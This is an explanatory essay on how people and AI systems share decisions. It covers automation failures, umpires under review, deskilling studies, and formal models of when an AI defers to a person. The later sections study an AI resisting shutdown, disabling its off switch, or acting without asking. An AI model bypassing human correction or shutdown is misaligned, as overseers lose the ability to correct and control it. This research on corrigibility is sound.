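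The computer has to know how the plane is moving even in the air. Boeing's 737 MAX had larger engines than earlier 737s, which changed how the plane handled with its nose high. Boeing added software called MCAS, which pushed the nose down when the *angle of attack*, the angle between the wing and the oncoming air, became too large. The plane had two sensors to measure this angle, but MCAS used only one at a time.

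In October 2018, the sensor MCAS was using on a Lion Air flight read about 21 degrees too high. MCAS pushed the nose down, the captain brought it back up, and MCAS pushed it down again. This happened more than 20 times before the crew lost control and the plane crashed, killing 189 people. A false reading on an Ethiopian Airlines flight in March 2019 led to a second crash, which killed 157.

MCAS did what its designers intended for a plane whose nose was too high, but the nose was not too high. A minimal-intervention system can make the same error. If a faulty sensor shows a truck 10 metres ahead on an empty road, full braking is the smallest correction that satisfies the formula. But MCAS was also far from minimal, because each time it acted, it moved the plane's horizontal stabilizer further, until pulling back on the control column could no longer raise the nose.

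The pilots could formally overrule MCAS, since two switches cut power to the motor it used. But a right to overrule a machine helps only as far as a person can act on it in the time available. The day before the Lion Air crash, another crew had flown the same plane with the same fault, used the switches and landed safely. Boeing had not described MCAS in the pilots' manuals, though, so the next crew had to diagnose a system they had never heard of while struggling to control the plane. The Ethiopian pilots used the switches but then couldn't turn the stabilizer by hand at the speed they were flying.

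Boeing's redesigned MCAS compares the readings of both angle-of-attack sensors and stays inactive if they differ too much. It acts only once each time the angle becomes too large, and it can't move the stabilizer further than the pilots can counteract with the control column. The last two changes limit the harm of a false reading even when both sensors are wrong.

### Umpires under review

Professional tennis, unlike accident records, can show how people change their decisions when they know a machine may overrule them. In 2006, tournaments began letting players challenge line calls. A camera system called Hawk-Eye estimated where the ball had landed, showed the result on a large screen and overturned the umpire's call if it was wrong. Players had two or three challenges per set and lost one only if the original call was upheld.

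Almog and colleagues compared 109 men's matches from before the change, when Hawk-Eye recorded the ball but couldn't overturn a call, with 589 matches played under the new rule. Hawk-Eye's average error is 3.6 mm, so they treated its readings as the truth. They counted the umpires' original mistakes, including those that a challenge later corrected:

| Balls | Wrong calls before | Change after |
|---|---|---|
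| All within 100 mm of the line | 13.9% | 1.1 points lower (8% fewer) |
| Up to 20 mm outside the line | About 25% | 8.5 points higher (34% more) |
| Serves within 20 mm of the line | 31.9% | 7.3 points higher (23% more) |
| Other shots within 100 mm of the line | 13.6% | 2.3 points lower (17% fewer) |

The overall fall of 8% is not statistically significant once the comparison accounts for differences between points and matches, so it's only weak evidence that umpires became more accurate. The other three changes are significant.

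Umpires made more mistakes on balls just outside the line because they began calling "in" more often. On balls within 20 mm of the line, they called "in" 42.8% of the time before the new rule and 49% of the time under it. The same change reduced their mistakes on balls that were slightly in.

The rules of tennis gave umpires a reason to call more balls in. If an umpire wrongly calls a ball in, play continues, and a successful challenge gives the point to the right player. If she wrongly calls it out, the point stops and no review can restart it from the same position. She then has to decide in front of a crowd whether to replay the point or award it, and either choice will anger one of the players. Nobody told umpires to change their calls, and the change took more than a year to appear in full.

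On serves, unlike other shots, umpires mainly shifted towards calling the ball "in", probably because they know when a serve is coming and roughly where it will land. They were already concentrating, so they had little accuracy to gain. In longer exchanges, they could still improve by paying closer attention. The shift towards "in" was clearest in early rounds, where tournaments use more part-time officials.

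### What the 37% means

Almog and colleagues also estimated how strongly umpires wanted to avoid wrongly calling a ball out. They modelled an umpire for whom a correct call is worth 1, a wrong call is worth 0, and close attention takes effort. Before the change, umpires were right on 84.9% of "in" calls and 87.6% of "out" calls. They used these figures to estimate how much effort attention took, since umpires who found it easier to concentrate would have been right more often.

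They then assumed that this cost stayed the same and used umpires' decisions under review to estimate the value umpires placed on an overturned call. For a wrong "out" call, the value was −0.37. The gap between a correct call and this mistake had grown from 1 to 1.37, so umpires cared 37% more about it. For an overturned "in" call, the value was 0.10, too close to 0 to count as a change.

The 37% added weight applies only to mistakes that a challenge exposed. Players challenged about 45% of wrong "out" calls, and the model includes no extra penalty for the rest, so the added weight averages about 17% across all wrong "out" calls. The 37% estimate is also uncertain, with a margin of error from roughly 14% to 61%, and it depends on the model's assumption about how umpires weigh attention against embarrassment.

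### Better decisions from a more biased umpire

Hawk-Eye corrected many of the umpires' calls, so those calls are only part of the result. Daniel Martin, one of the researchers, says in Kellogg Insight's *AI Has Entered the Court. Is This Changing Umpires’ Calls?* (2024) that final decisions are "way better".

The study's figures support him. Players challenged somewhat more than 40% of wrong calls, so the share of calls on all close balls that were wrong and stayed wrong would have fallen from 13.9% to about 7%. Balls just outside the line are the hardest case for his claim, because umpires' mistakes there rose from about 25% to 33.5%. If players challenged those mistakes at the usual rate, about 20% of the calls would still have ended up wrong, down from about 25%. Players may have challenged less often when the ball was so close, in which case the gain was smaller or absent.

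The bias would matter more if the machine caught fewer mistakes. Suppose a hospital's AI could block a doctor from sending a patient home but couldn't block an unnecessary admission. Doctors might start admitting more patients to avoid a public correction, and the AI wouldn't flag the unnecessary admissions. An organization that measured only the AI's accuracy would miss this change, so it needs to record how often people make each kind of decision before and after it introduces the AI.

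Almog and colleagues warn that people may also stop trying because they expect the machine to catch any mistake. They found little sign of this in tennis, where being corrected is embarrassing. But they cite evidence that inexperienced football referees treat technology as a safety net, and they worry that cars that steer themselves back into lane will encourage drivers to ignore the road.

Most leading professional tennis tournaments have since gone further and use cameras to make the line calls. When a machine is this accurate and the question is this narrow, letting a person answer first mostly adds mistakes for the machine to correct.

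### When nobody can measure the right answer

Managers at the fashion retailer Zalando can suggest discounts based on what they know about fashion trends. Almog and colleagues summarize a 2024 study by Huelden, Jascisens, Roemheld and Werner, who found that the managers' good suggestions made money but their poor ones, which came partly from overconfidence, cancelled the gain. Huelden and colleagues concluded that software could recover much of the loss by predicting which suggestions would be harmful and blocking them.

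The appeal is that the company would keep what managers know and discard their bad guesses. But if the software blocks a discount because it predicts poor sales, nobody finds out whether the manager had noticed a trend that wasn't in the data. The software could then keep appearing accurate while blocking good ideas. Zalando could guard against this by letting through a small random share of the suggestions the software would have blocked and comparing the results with the software's predictions. Managers may also adapt as the umpires did, and suggest only discounts that look ordinary enough to pass.

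The problem is worse in a bail court. In *Kellogg Insight*, Almog imagines an algorithm that can overturn a judge's decision to release a defendant and suggests that judges might respond by releasing fewer people. Court records can show that a release was a mistake if the defendant commits a crime, but they would hardly show a mistaken detention, because nobody can observe what the defendant would have done if released.

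Some Chinese courts have used software that warns judges when a draft ruling departs from rulings in similar cases. Such a warning measures consistency. It could expose a judge who punishes one group more harshly than her colleagues do, but it will also flag a judge who has noticed an important difference between cases that look alike on paper. A judge who repeats a mistake that all her colleagues make will get no warning. The software is an adviser if only the judge sees the warning. If the warning also goes to her superiors without her consent, the software helps supervise her, and she has a reason to follow earlier rulings even when she thinks they were wrong.

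### Conditions for overruling

An organization should therefore check whether it can determine, independently of the AI, who was right when the AI and a person disagreed. A camera can show whether a line call was correct, and a crash report can show whether a car that didn't brake should have. If the only standard is what other people usually decide, an AI with the power to overrule will enforce the usual decision even when it is wrong.

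The best reason to let an AI intervene rather than only advise is lack of time. If the driver heading for the truck hears a warning at 33.3 metres and takes 1.5 seconds to react, she travels 30 metres before braking and hits the truck at about 19 m/s, barely below her original speed. To stop in time, she would need the warning at about 63 metres, when many attentive drivers would not yet have braked and would find it annoying. A physician writing a prescription usually has minutes, so the AI can hold her order and refer it to a pharmacist. This gives the AI the power to delay a treatment but leaves the choice of treatment to people.

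The more harm false interventions do, the rarer they need to be. If each did only a tenth of the harm of the mistake it replaced, the break-even false-alert rate in the earlier hospital example would be ten times higher. Adding up harms this way leaves out who suffers them. A braking system that prevents a hundred crashes and causes five does a lot of good, but the five may involve careful drivers who would never have needed it. In Toyota Research Institute's *TRI CEO Dr. Gill Pratt presents at the 2017 CES* (2017), Pratt observed that people tolerate a lot of human error but almost no deaths caused by flaws in a machine. This stricter standard for machines seems partly reasonable when the machine overruled a person who was right.

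People also need a way to contest an intervention. Tennis players had a well-designed and easy way to challenge the umpire. They had a limited number of challenges, which discouraged frivolous use, and they kept a challenge if they were right. Contesting a machine is harder when there is little time, so a driver or pilot needs a control that works immediately and that she has practised using. In slower settings, a second person can review the block. The organization could also use the records of these reviews to estimate how often the AI is wrong, but the estimate would be too low because busy people will let some wrong blocks stand.

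By these tests, the steroid prescription for the diabetic patient is a poor candidate for blocking. The physician may have good reason to put the pain first, the record can't show whether she is right, and there is time to ask her. A misplaced decimal point that makes a dose ten times too large is a better candidate. Almost no correct order calls for a dose that large, the patient could die before anyone notices, and a pharmacist can release the order within minutes if the physician intended the dose.

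## Effects on human learning, skill and reasoning

Working with an AI that improves a physician's decisions may weaken or strengthen her ability to make them alone. A hospital can't tell which if it records only the decisions she makes with the AI, because those don't measure her unaided ability. *Deskilling* is a fall in unaided ability after working with automation. A trainee who produces good work with the AI may never develop the ability to do it alone.

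To separate people's skill from their performance with AI, researchers let them practise with AI and then test them without it. In *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026), people solved logic puzzles alone, then with AI available on request, then alone again. Those who had asked for the AI did worse on the final puzzles. But participants chose whether to ask, and those who were struggling had more reason to, which may explain the difference. A stronger design randomly assigns some people to practise without AI.

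Employers seldom run such tests. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) argues that controlled studies measure learning in small groups, while records of AI use at work cover far more people but reveal little about whether they are forming new skills. The records show people applying skills they already have. The paper doesn't claim that AI is eroding learning at scale.

### Students practising mathematics

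Bastani, Bastani and colleagues (2024) randomly assigned classrooms at a Turkish high school to practise mathematics with or without a chatbot (*Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning*). The study involved nearly 1,000 students in about fifty classrooms, over four 90-minute sessions in autumn 2023, according to PsyPost's *Unrestricted generative AI harms high school math learning*. In each session a teacher reviewed a topic, the students practised, and then they took a test without help.

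One group practised with textbooks and notes. Another had "GPT Base", which worked like ordinary ChatGPT. A third had "GPT Tutor", which ran on the same model, GPT-4, but had instructions to give hints instead of answers. The working paper, *Generative AI Can Harm Learning*, and a report by the broadcaster KQED, *Kids who use ChatGPT as a study assistant do worse on tests*, give these results relative to the students without AI:

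| Tool | Practice problems | Test without AI |
|---|---|---|
| GPT Base | 48% better | 17% worse |
| GPT Tutor | 127% better | About the same |

On the test, students who had used GPT Base did worse than those who had used only their books, and students who had used GPT Tutor did no better than the books group. A school that looked only at practice scores would have judged both chatbots a success. The students wouldn't have noticed the problem either, since Knowledge at Wharton reports that those who used AI were too optimistic about how much they had learned.

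Random assignment makes this good evidence that GPT Base lowered the scores. But the trial covered one school and about 15% of a year's mathematics, and each test came soon after the practice. The trial can't show whether the gap would last, or whether students would use the chatbot differently after a few bad marks. The chatbot's mistakes may also have misled some students. A newer model would make fewer mistakes, but that could make copying its answers more tempting.

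### Programmers learning a new tool

Professionals also learn less when an AI does the work. For *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) recruited 52 programmers, over half with at least seven years' experience, to learn Trio, a Python library for running several operations at once. None had used it before. They had 35 minutes for two tasks, and a random half had access to an AI assistant that could write the full solution.

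Everyone then took a quiz without AI. It tested debugging, reading code and understanding concepts, skills Shen and Tamkin chose because people need them to supervise AI-written code. The AI group scored 4.15 points lower out of 27, or about 15 percentage points. The paper reports the gap as 17%, and Anthropic, where Tamkin works, gives the averages as 50% with AI and 67% without. The gap was largest for debugging.

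The AI group finished slightly sooner on average, but the difference could easily be due to chance. The time limit probably hid some of the AI's advantage, because four of the 26 people without AI did not finish the second task, while everyone with AI did.

Shen and Tamkin think people learned by making mistakes. The median programmer without AI hit three errors, compared with one for those with AI. Some of these errors came from misunderstanding how Trio works, and the programmer had to correct that misunderstanding to fix them.

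Screen recordings showed that people used the assistant in very different ways:

| How they used the AI | People | Average time | Quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write everything | 4 | 19.5 min | 39% |
| Asked questions at first, then had it write everything | 4 | 22 min | 35% |
| Had it find and fix errors repeatedly | 4 | 31 min | 24% |
| Asked only about concepts | 7 | 22 min | 65% |
| Asked for code together with explanations | 3 | 24 min | 68% |
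| Had it write code, then asked questions to understand it | 2 | 24 min | 86% |

Nobody assigned people to these patterns, so better or keener programmers may simply have asked better questions. The groups are also very small. Still, the table suggests that how people use an AI matters more than whether they use it. Working slowly wasn't enough, since people who retyped the AI's code took longer than those who pasted it but scored no better.

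The experiment lasted about an hour. Participants earned a flat fee, were told to finish as fast as possible, and had no reason to think they would need Trio again. An employee who will use a library for years might try harder to understand it. But Shen and Tamkin expect larger losses with coding agents, which leave the person even less to do than a chat assistant does.

Unaided ability was hard to measure in their pilot studies. In the first two, between a quarter and a third of the people assigned to work without AI used it anyway, despite explicit warnings. The researchers then switched to another recruitment platform and checked screen recordings.

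Evidence over longer periods is observational. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) followed 10,419 users of Codeforces, a programming practice and contest website that doesn't enforce any limit on AI, from 2018 to 2025. Among most users, a pattern of practice that may indicate reliance on AI was associated with slower growth in skill. This association did not appear among users on the rosters of two major competitions, the ICPC and the IOI. People preparing for an AI-free contest may take care to use AI in ways that build skill, or the contests may select people who already do.

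### Endoscopists with the AI switched off

The students and programmers in these experiments were learning something new, but experts can also lose a skill they already have, and the best-known evidence for this comes from colonoscopy. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) studied 19 endoscopists at four Polish centres, who had practised medicine for nearly 28 years on average. In late 2021 the centres began using an AI that marks possible growths on the screen. The AI was on some days and off others, so the researchers could compare unaided colonoscopies from before and after the endoscopists got used to it.

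Researchers measured the *adenoma detection rate*, the share of colonoscopies in which the endoscopist finds at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer.

| Period | AI | Colonoscopies | Adenoma detection rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three months before | None | 795 | 28.4% |
| Three months after | Off | 648 | 22.4% |
| Three months after | On | 734 | 25.3% |

Endoscopists' detection rate without AI fell by 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5), and adjusting for patients' age and sex made little difference. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that relying on the AI made endoscopists less motivated, focused and responsible when it was off. That would be more a change of habit than a loss of knowledge, and a change of habit seems likelier after only three months. A centre could test this by leaving the AI off for several weeks to see whether detection recovered.

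But the study had no comparison group of endoscopists who never used AI, and other things changed at the same time. In January 2022 Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme, so the centres could take more patients from their waiting lists. They did 1,382 colonoscopies in the second period, up from 795. Endoscopists may have been more rushed, and the new patients may have had fewer adenomas. Detection rates fell most at the two centres that had started with the highest rates, as one would expect if those rates had been high partly by luck.

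In the last row of the table, endoscopists using the AI found adenomas in only 25.3% of patients. An earlier trial of the same AI found that it raised detection by about a fifth, which would have taken the original 28.4% to about 34%. Deskilling could have lowered the AI-assisted rate too, since the endoscopist still steers the camera. But a change in patients or workload could equally have lowered the rates both with and without AI.

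If the deskilling is real, trials in which the same people work with and without an AI could also overstate its benefit, because the improvement may only make up for skill those people lost by using it. Endoscopists did 2.9 points better with the AI on than with it off in the same months, but 3.1 points worse than before it was introduced.

The damage was limited, at least in this period. Endoscopists found as many advanced adenomas per colonoscopy as before, and they found no fewer cancers. A journal commentary on later work by Okumura and colleagues, *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, takes the opposite view from Budzyń and colleagues and calls the results a reassuring signal for AI-assisted colonoscopy.

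### People who learned from AI

Teaching tools that withhold answers have produced modest gains. *One Click Away* reports a two-year trial in 18 middle schools in Tennessee. Randomly assigned students used Khan Academy, an online collection of lessons and exercises, with an AI tutor set to coach them. Their mathematics scores rose by 0.06 to 0.08 standard deviations over a school year. If the scores follow a bell curve, that would move a student from the 50th percentile to about the 53rd. The gains were similar to those from Khan Academy practice alone, so the exercises may account for most of them.

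A trial in Taipei found a larger effect from using an algorithm to choose each student's next problem. About 770 students at ten high schools took a five-month Python course with the same AI tutor. The Hechinger Report says the tutor's designers built it not to give away answers. Half the students got a fixed sequence of problems, and for the rest the algorithm adjusted the difficulty based on their work and conversations with the tutor. According to *Effective personalized AI tutors*, the second group scored 0.15 standard deviations higher on a final exam without AI. Because both groups had the tutor, the trial measures the value of the sequencing, not of the tutor.

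Smaller experiments also found gains. Vanzo, Pal Chowdhury and Sachan (2024), in *GPT-4 as a Homework Tutor can Improve Student*, replaced ordinary homework with GPT-4 sessions for some students in four high-school classes, and those students improved more in grammar. Pardos and Bhandari (2024), in *ChatGPT-generated help produces learning gains equivalent to human tutor-authored help*, gave 274 people mathematics problems with hints from ChatGPT, hints from human tutors or no hints. Only the ChatGPT group learned significantly more than the group without hints. The difference between the two groups with hints was not significant, so the experiment doesn't show that ChatGPT's hints were better.

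An AI can also coach the teacher. *LLM Support for Tutors* describes Tutor CoPilot, which Rose Wang and colleagues at Stanford built for online tutors. It uses GPT-4 to suggest hints, explanations and questions, and the tutor decides what to tell the student. The article reports that it made tutors more effective. To find out whether the tutors' own skills improved, researchers would have to observe them teaching without the tool.

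Professional Go players study with AI but compete without it, so they have strong reasons to learn from it, and their games are evidence of how well they play unaided. Shin, Kim and colleagues (2023) examined millions of moves that professionals made between 1950 and 2021. After programs began beating the best players in 2016, professionals made better decisions, as rated by a strong Go program, and tried more new moves. Other changes in the game could have contributed, and players may have memorized some of the AI's openings.

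### What separates gain from loss

People seem to learn more when they have to think about the problem themselves. Programmers who asked only about concepts still had to write the code and fix its errors. Students with GPT Tutor had to turn a hint into an answer, and they avoided the harm that GPT Base caused. In the logic-puzzle experiment, people asked for AI more often when asking was easier, so a small delay or an extra step might keep them making some effort themselves. Cognitive forcing creates such a delay, but its trials measured decisions, not learning.

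People may still learn well if they make the effort after getting help rather than before. The two programmers with the highest scores had the AI write the code first, then asked it questions until they understood. This is weak evidence, but it suggests that an early answer does less harm to people who then test themselves on it.

Feedback on a person's own attempt shows her what she got wrong, which a finished answer may not. Clinicians at Penda Health triggered fewer red alerts after weeks of having an AI check their entries, though they may partly have learned how to avoid setting off the alerts. Go players can likewise compare their own moves with those a Go program rates highest.

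Regular work without the AI gives people practice and shows them whether they still need its help. That check matters because people judge their own learning badly, as the Turkish students did. But these experiments compared whole tools and did not test effort, feedback and unaided practice separately. GPT Tutor's results also show that preventing harm to learning is easier than improving on ordinary study.

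### Angels on the shoulder

Forethought, a research organization concerned with the transition to advanced AI, has proposed "angels-on-the-shoulder" (*Design Sketches*, 2026), tools that would help people learn and reason in daily life. Forethought published the proposals in January 2026 as a rough research note and has no trial results for them. *Design sketches for a more sensible world* (2026) describes the whole series as early sketches.

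A *personalised learning system* would find out what someone wants to learn, test what she already knows and build a curriculum around the gaps. It would fit short lessons into her day and revise the plan as she progressed. It might also detect from her work a topic that keeps confusing her and offer a course on it.

*Reflection scaffolding* would act as a coach for someone facing a hard choice, such as whether to move to another city for a job. The user would do most of the talking, while the AI would ask questions, point out what it noticed and object when something seemed wrong, to help the user separate what they want from what they think they ought to want. It would refer anyone in a mental health crisis to expert help.

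A *guardian angel* would run in the background and step in when the user was about to do something she might regret, such as sending an angry email. Depending on the severity, it might do nothing, show a faint visual cue, ask a question or give an explicit warning. It could optionally alert a trusted outsider. The other responses are advisory, but the alert would be supervisory if the AI could send it without her consent.

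The most immediate objection is that such a tool would warn people too often. Suppose someone writes 250 messages a week and would regret one of them. If the AI catches 80% of regrettable messages and wrongly flags 2% of the rest, she gets about five false warnings a week, and only about one warning in seven is right. Forethought accepts that guardian angels would need to be highly reliable before people tolerated them.

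Another objection is that people would come to depend on the tools. Forethought wants learning to feel "effortless", whereas Dan Cohen argues in his newsletter Humane Ingenuity that gaining expertise often has to be mentally taxing. The experiments on programmers and students support Cohen where the AI does the thinking for people. They don't show that removing other kinds of effort is harmful, and the Taipei algorithm helped students by finding suitable exercises for them. A reflection coach, like a tutor, may improve a person's reasoning only while it is asking the questions. To find out whether she has become better at reasoning herself, she would have to be tested on a decision made without it.

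The hardest objection concerns whose values the tool would serve. Forethought says it should aim for choices the user will still endorse later. But a coach that talks with her every day will influence what she endorses, so her later approval isn't an independent test. The builder's interests may also differ from hers. Forethought suggests a workplace assistant that has the organization's handbook and policies, which could easily steer an employee towards what her employer would prefer. Forethought also warns of "fallen angels" that constrain or manipulate people, and admits that guardian angels could seem paternalistic. It expects that many of the people who would gain most from reflection are the least open to it.

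### Supervisors who need the skill they are losing

As Mitchell and colleagues argue, supervising an AI takes skills that people may lose by leaving the work to it. Beginners may never gain them. Advanced programmers in *Looks Fine to Me* fixed far more silent defects than beginners, so if AI help keeps beginners from becoming advanced, a company will have fewer people who can find the AI's mistakes. Debugging, the skill that suffered most in Shen and Tamkin's experiment, is the one people need to supervise an AI that writes code.

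In the earlier worked example, the physician's supervision cut the AI's error rate from 10% to 8.8%. If she loses skill and corrects only 20% of its errors instead of 30%, the rate rises to 9.8%. If she also spoils 3% of its correct answers instead of 2%, the rate reaches 10.7%, and the hospital would have fewer errors if the AI worked unsupervised. The hospital might then conclude that supervision is useless, even though its own way of working had caused her to lose the skill that made supervision useful.

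This circle is plausible but unproven, because no study described here has followed supervisors for years to see whether they catch fewer errors.

### Which skills are worth keeping

One reply is that people have always given up skills when machines took over the work. Accounting software freed accountants from routine calculation, and few people would want them to practise it by hand. Shen and Tamkin partly agree. They left code writing out of their quiz because AI or a web search can easily correct syntax errors, and they expect remembering syntax to matter less than designing systems.

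The reply is right about skills that nobody needs for checking the machine, working without it or learning something else. The last condition is easy to overlook. The programmers without AI probably became better at debugging because they had to fix their own faulty code. A company that stopped teaching people to write code because AI writes it might also stop producing people who can debug.

Practising without AI to maintain a skill can sometimes harm patients. Budzyń and colleagues cite an analysis of 20 trials in which AI raised adenoma detection by 8.1 percentage points. If a clinic switched the AI off in one colonoscopy in ten for practice, endoscopists would miss adenomas in about eight more patients per 1,000. Suppose this practice fully prevented the six-point fall in detection seen in Poland, but helped only when the AI was unavailable. The practice would then be worthwhile only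 if the AI was unavailable for at least about 12% of colonoscopies, far more than one would expect from ordinary breakdowns. It would be easier to justify if it also made endoscopists better when the AI is on.

Clinicians can practice unaided without withholding the AI's help from any patient. Endoscopists could search recorded colonoscopies for adenomas, which would take staff time but put no patient at risk. In fields where people read still images, they can record their own answer before the AI shows its marks, as radiologists were asked to do in the MASAI trial. The patient benefits from both the radiologist's judgment and the AI's, and the radiologist gets practice and feedback, though the reading takes slightly longer.

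The sacrifice may be even smaller for programmers. Those who asked the AI only about concepts took 2.5 minutes longer than those who had it write everything, but scored 65% on the quiz rather than 39%. Even if only part of that difference came from how they used the AI, the extra time would be worthwhile for someone who will work with the library for years, though not for someone who needs it once.

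Employers may still not accept the lost time, because they notice it at once and notice the lost skill much later, perhaps after the employee has left. The risk is greatest for beginners. Shen and Tamkin note that junior workers, who still have to learn the job, tend to gain the most productivity from AI. An experienced physician who has grown careless may regain lost skills with practice, but a trainee who has always worked with the AI may never have learned them. A hospital could test trainees without the AI before allowing them to approve the AI's orders, and repeat the test periodically for everyone who approves them.

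## When an AI should defer to a person who makes mistakes

A physician can pass such a test and still be wrong about some orders, including some that the AI gets right. *Deference* means an AI yields to a person's decision even when its own estimate differs. Whether it should defer depends on how often each is wrong and whether the AI's designers gave it the right aims.

### The off-switch game

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) reduces the problem to a single decision. An AI is considering an action that may be good or bad for a person. It can act without asking her, switch itself off (worth 0), or propose the action and wait for her to either allow it or switch the AI off. The AI's only goal is to do what is best for her, but it is unsure what that is. Despite the game's name, she is a gate in Baum and Laux's sense if the AI waits, because it does not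 act until she answers.

Say the action is worth +10 with probability 0.6 and −10 with probability 0.4. Acting at once is worth 2 on average. A person who never erred would allow the good actions and stop the bad ones, for an average of 6. If she errs at rate *e* on both kinds, deferring to her is worth

0.6 × 10 × (1 − e) − 0.4 × 10 × e = 6 − 10e

This is more than 2 as long as *e* is below 0.4, so the AI should defer even to someone who is wrong in 35% of cases. The 0.4 limit is the AI's own chance of being wrong if it acts. This is the hospital's routing rule for the case where reviews are free.

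If the AI puts the probability of a good action at 0.9, acting is worth 8 and deferring is worth 9 − 10*e*. The limit on *e* therefore falls to 0.1, above which acting is better than deferring.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that if the person never errs, waiting for her decision is never worse than the alternatives, however confident the AI is. Waiting is strictly better whenever the AI thinks the action could be either good or bad, because it learns which from her answer. An AI that is completely certain has nothing to learn from her, so it has a reason to bypass her if she might be wrong.

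The person's answer helps only because it depends on whether the action is good. If the AI were switched off at random just as often, waiting would never be better than the better of acting and stopping.

A flat error rate may be unfair to people, who might take more care when more is at stake. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues model a person who allows an action worth *U* with probability

1 / (1 + exp(−U/β))

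where a larger *β* means more random choices. With *β* = 5, she is wrong 45% of the time about actions worth +1 or −1, but only 12% of the time about actions worth +10 or −10. If the AI's estimate of the action's value follows a bell curve with mean *μ* and variance *σ*², the gain from waiting is

σ² × (how steeply her chance of allowing the action rises with its value) − |μ| × (chance that she reverses the AI's best guess)

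The steepness is an average over the possible values. The first term is the value she adds by responding to the action's value, and the second is the value that would be lost if she reversed the AI at random. The paper's example of a case where waiting fails is a car driving an unaccompanied toddler to preschool. The car's task is clear and the toddler can't judge how well it is driving, so it would be irresponsible to give the child a big red off switch.

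### Misplaced confidence

These calculations use the AI's own estimate, which may be wrong. In the next table, the AI estimates a 0.9 chance that the action is good, and the person errs 20% of the time. By the AI's figures, acting is worth 8 and deferring is worth 7, so it acts in every row.

| True chance that the action is good | Acting | Deferring | Gain from deferring |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 8 | 7 | −1 |
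| 0.6 | 2 | 4 | 2 |
| 0.3 | −4 | 1 | 5 |
| 0.1 | −8 | −1 | 7 |

The further the AI's estimate is from the truth, the more the person could have improved the decision. The AI's overconfidence therefore makes her input more useful, but it also keeps the AI from deferring to her.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues conclude that an overconfident AI will be hard to correct and an underconfident one ineffective, so designers can't simply make the AI as unsure as possible. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) extends their model to other beliefs and other kinds of human irrationality.

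In the game, the AI also loses nothing by asking, and Freedman and Gleave pointed out in 2022 that the main results depend on this assumption. If each question lowers the payoff by 1, the limit on the person's error rate falls from 0.4 to 0.3 in the first example. With the same reduction, an AI with a confidence of 0.9 gains nothing by asking even a person who never errs.

A programmer's mistake can have the same effect as overconfidence. An AI is *corrigible* if it cooperates when people try to correct it or shut it down. Carey (2017), in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, constructs cases in which an error in the AI's model of what people might value removes its incentive to follow a shutdown command. (The off-switch game builds on CIRL, or cooperative inverse reinforcement learning.) Carey prefers systems that obey such commands under weaker assumptions, for instance only that one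 small, verified module works. *The Oversight Game* (2025) studies when to use limited human attention, and it also doesn't rely on the AI being uncertain about what people want.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also acknowledge that the person's answer is the AI's only source of information in their game. An AI that could learn the same thing elsewhere might have reason to disable the switch, find out, and then decide for itself.

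### Obeying orders or working out what she wants

The person in the off-switch game only permits or stops an action. In *Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017), the person gives orders, and a robot chooses whether to follow them. Both want the same outcome, but only she knows how much weight each consideration deserves. The robot has to learn the weights from her orders, some of which are mistakes.

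A robot that always obeys a person can never do better than her orders, but one that estimates her preferences from everything she has ordered can, because a single mistake has little effect on an estimate based on a long record. Suppose a physician nearly always orders the cheaper of two equivalent drugs and one day clicks on the expensive one by mistake. An AI that had learned her preference could order the cheaper drug.

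Milli and colleagues prove that, under their assumptions, the best robot that uses a person's orders to learn what she wants does at least as well on average, in every round, as a robot that always obeys. The learning robot obeys every order only if the person never makes mistakes. In the long run, its advantage over the obedient robot is larger when her orders are worse, though it also learns more slowly from bad orders.

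The proof assumes that the robot has the right list of considerations. Suppose the hospital's AI takes account of effectiveness and side effects but not price. When the physician orders a slightly weaker drug because the patient can't afford the better one, the AI treats her order as an error. In simulations by Milli and colleagues, robots missing some relevant considerations obeyed too little, and sometimes did worse than a robot that always obeyed. Adding irrelevant considerations was far less harmful, because it made the robot more obedient and the robot still did better than one that always obeyed. A designer who is unsure whether price matters should therefore include it.

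Milli and colleagues also give the robot a way to detect when its model leaves out something the person cares about. The robot obeys the first ten orders regardless, while checking whether it would have followed each one if that had been the first order it received. A robot that starts by giving the person the benefit of the doubt should nearly always pass this check. If it often fails, its model probably can't represent what the person cares about, so it keeps obeying. In the simulations, this robot did better than the ordinary version when the model left out considerations and just as well when it didn't.

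Even a person who never makes mistakes may not reveal her goal through her actions. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) proves a limit on what an AI can infer when every action that suits her goal would also suit another. For example, a physician who orders the cheapest drug may be trying to save money for the patient or for the hospital. An AI can't tell which by watching her order it, and the difference will matter once the two goals conflict.

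Milli and colleagues want robots to eventually decide for themselves when to follow an order. But they argue that, for now, designers should make robots err on the side of obedience, because no one has an accurate model of human preferences.

### When each of them sees only part of the picture

The person in the original off-switch game knows everything the AI knows. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) drops this assumption and finds that an AI may do best by sometimes acting without giving her the chance to switch it off, even if she reasons perfectly and shares its goal.

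In their example, a woman wants to delete some files. Her computer runs an old or a new operating system, and only she knows which. The AI has a piece of code that suits one of the two, and only the AI knows which. All four combinations are equally likely, and running the code has these values:

| Her system | Code for the old system | Code for the new system |
|---|---|---|
| Old | +3 | −5 |
| New | −1 | +5 |

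If the AI always asks, the person should refuse on the old system, since the average of +3 and −5 is negative, and agree on the new one. The average over all four combinations is then 1. The pair does better, averaging 1.75, if the AI runs the old-system code without asking and asks only about the new-system code. She then loses 1 in one combination but gains 3 in another.

This supports better communication as much as it supports bypassing her. If the AI tells her which code it has, she can pick exactly the two good combinations, and the average is 2 with the AI always deferring. Garber and colleagues prove more generally that if the AI can pass on everything it has observed, always deferring is among the best plans.

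However, partial improvements, such as letting an AI send a few more messages or giving the person more information, can make the AI defer less under the best plan. In a variant of the example, the person at first sees only the first digit of her system's version number, and the best plan is for the AI to ask every time. When she sees the whole number, the best plan has the AI run one type of code without asking. The average payoff rises from 1 to 1.33, but she has less control. This matters for agents whose logs are too long for anyone to read, because those agents can pass on only part of what they have observed.

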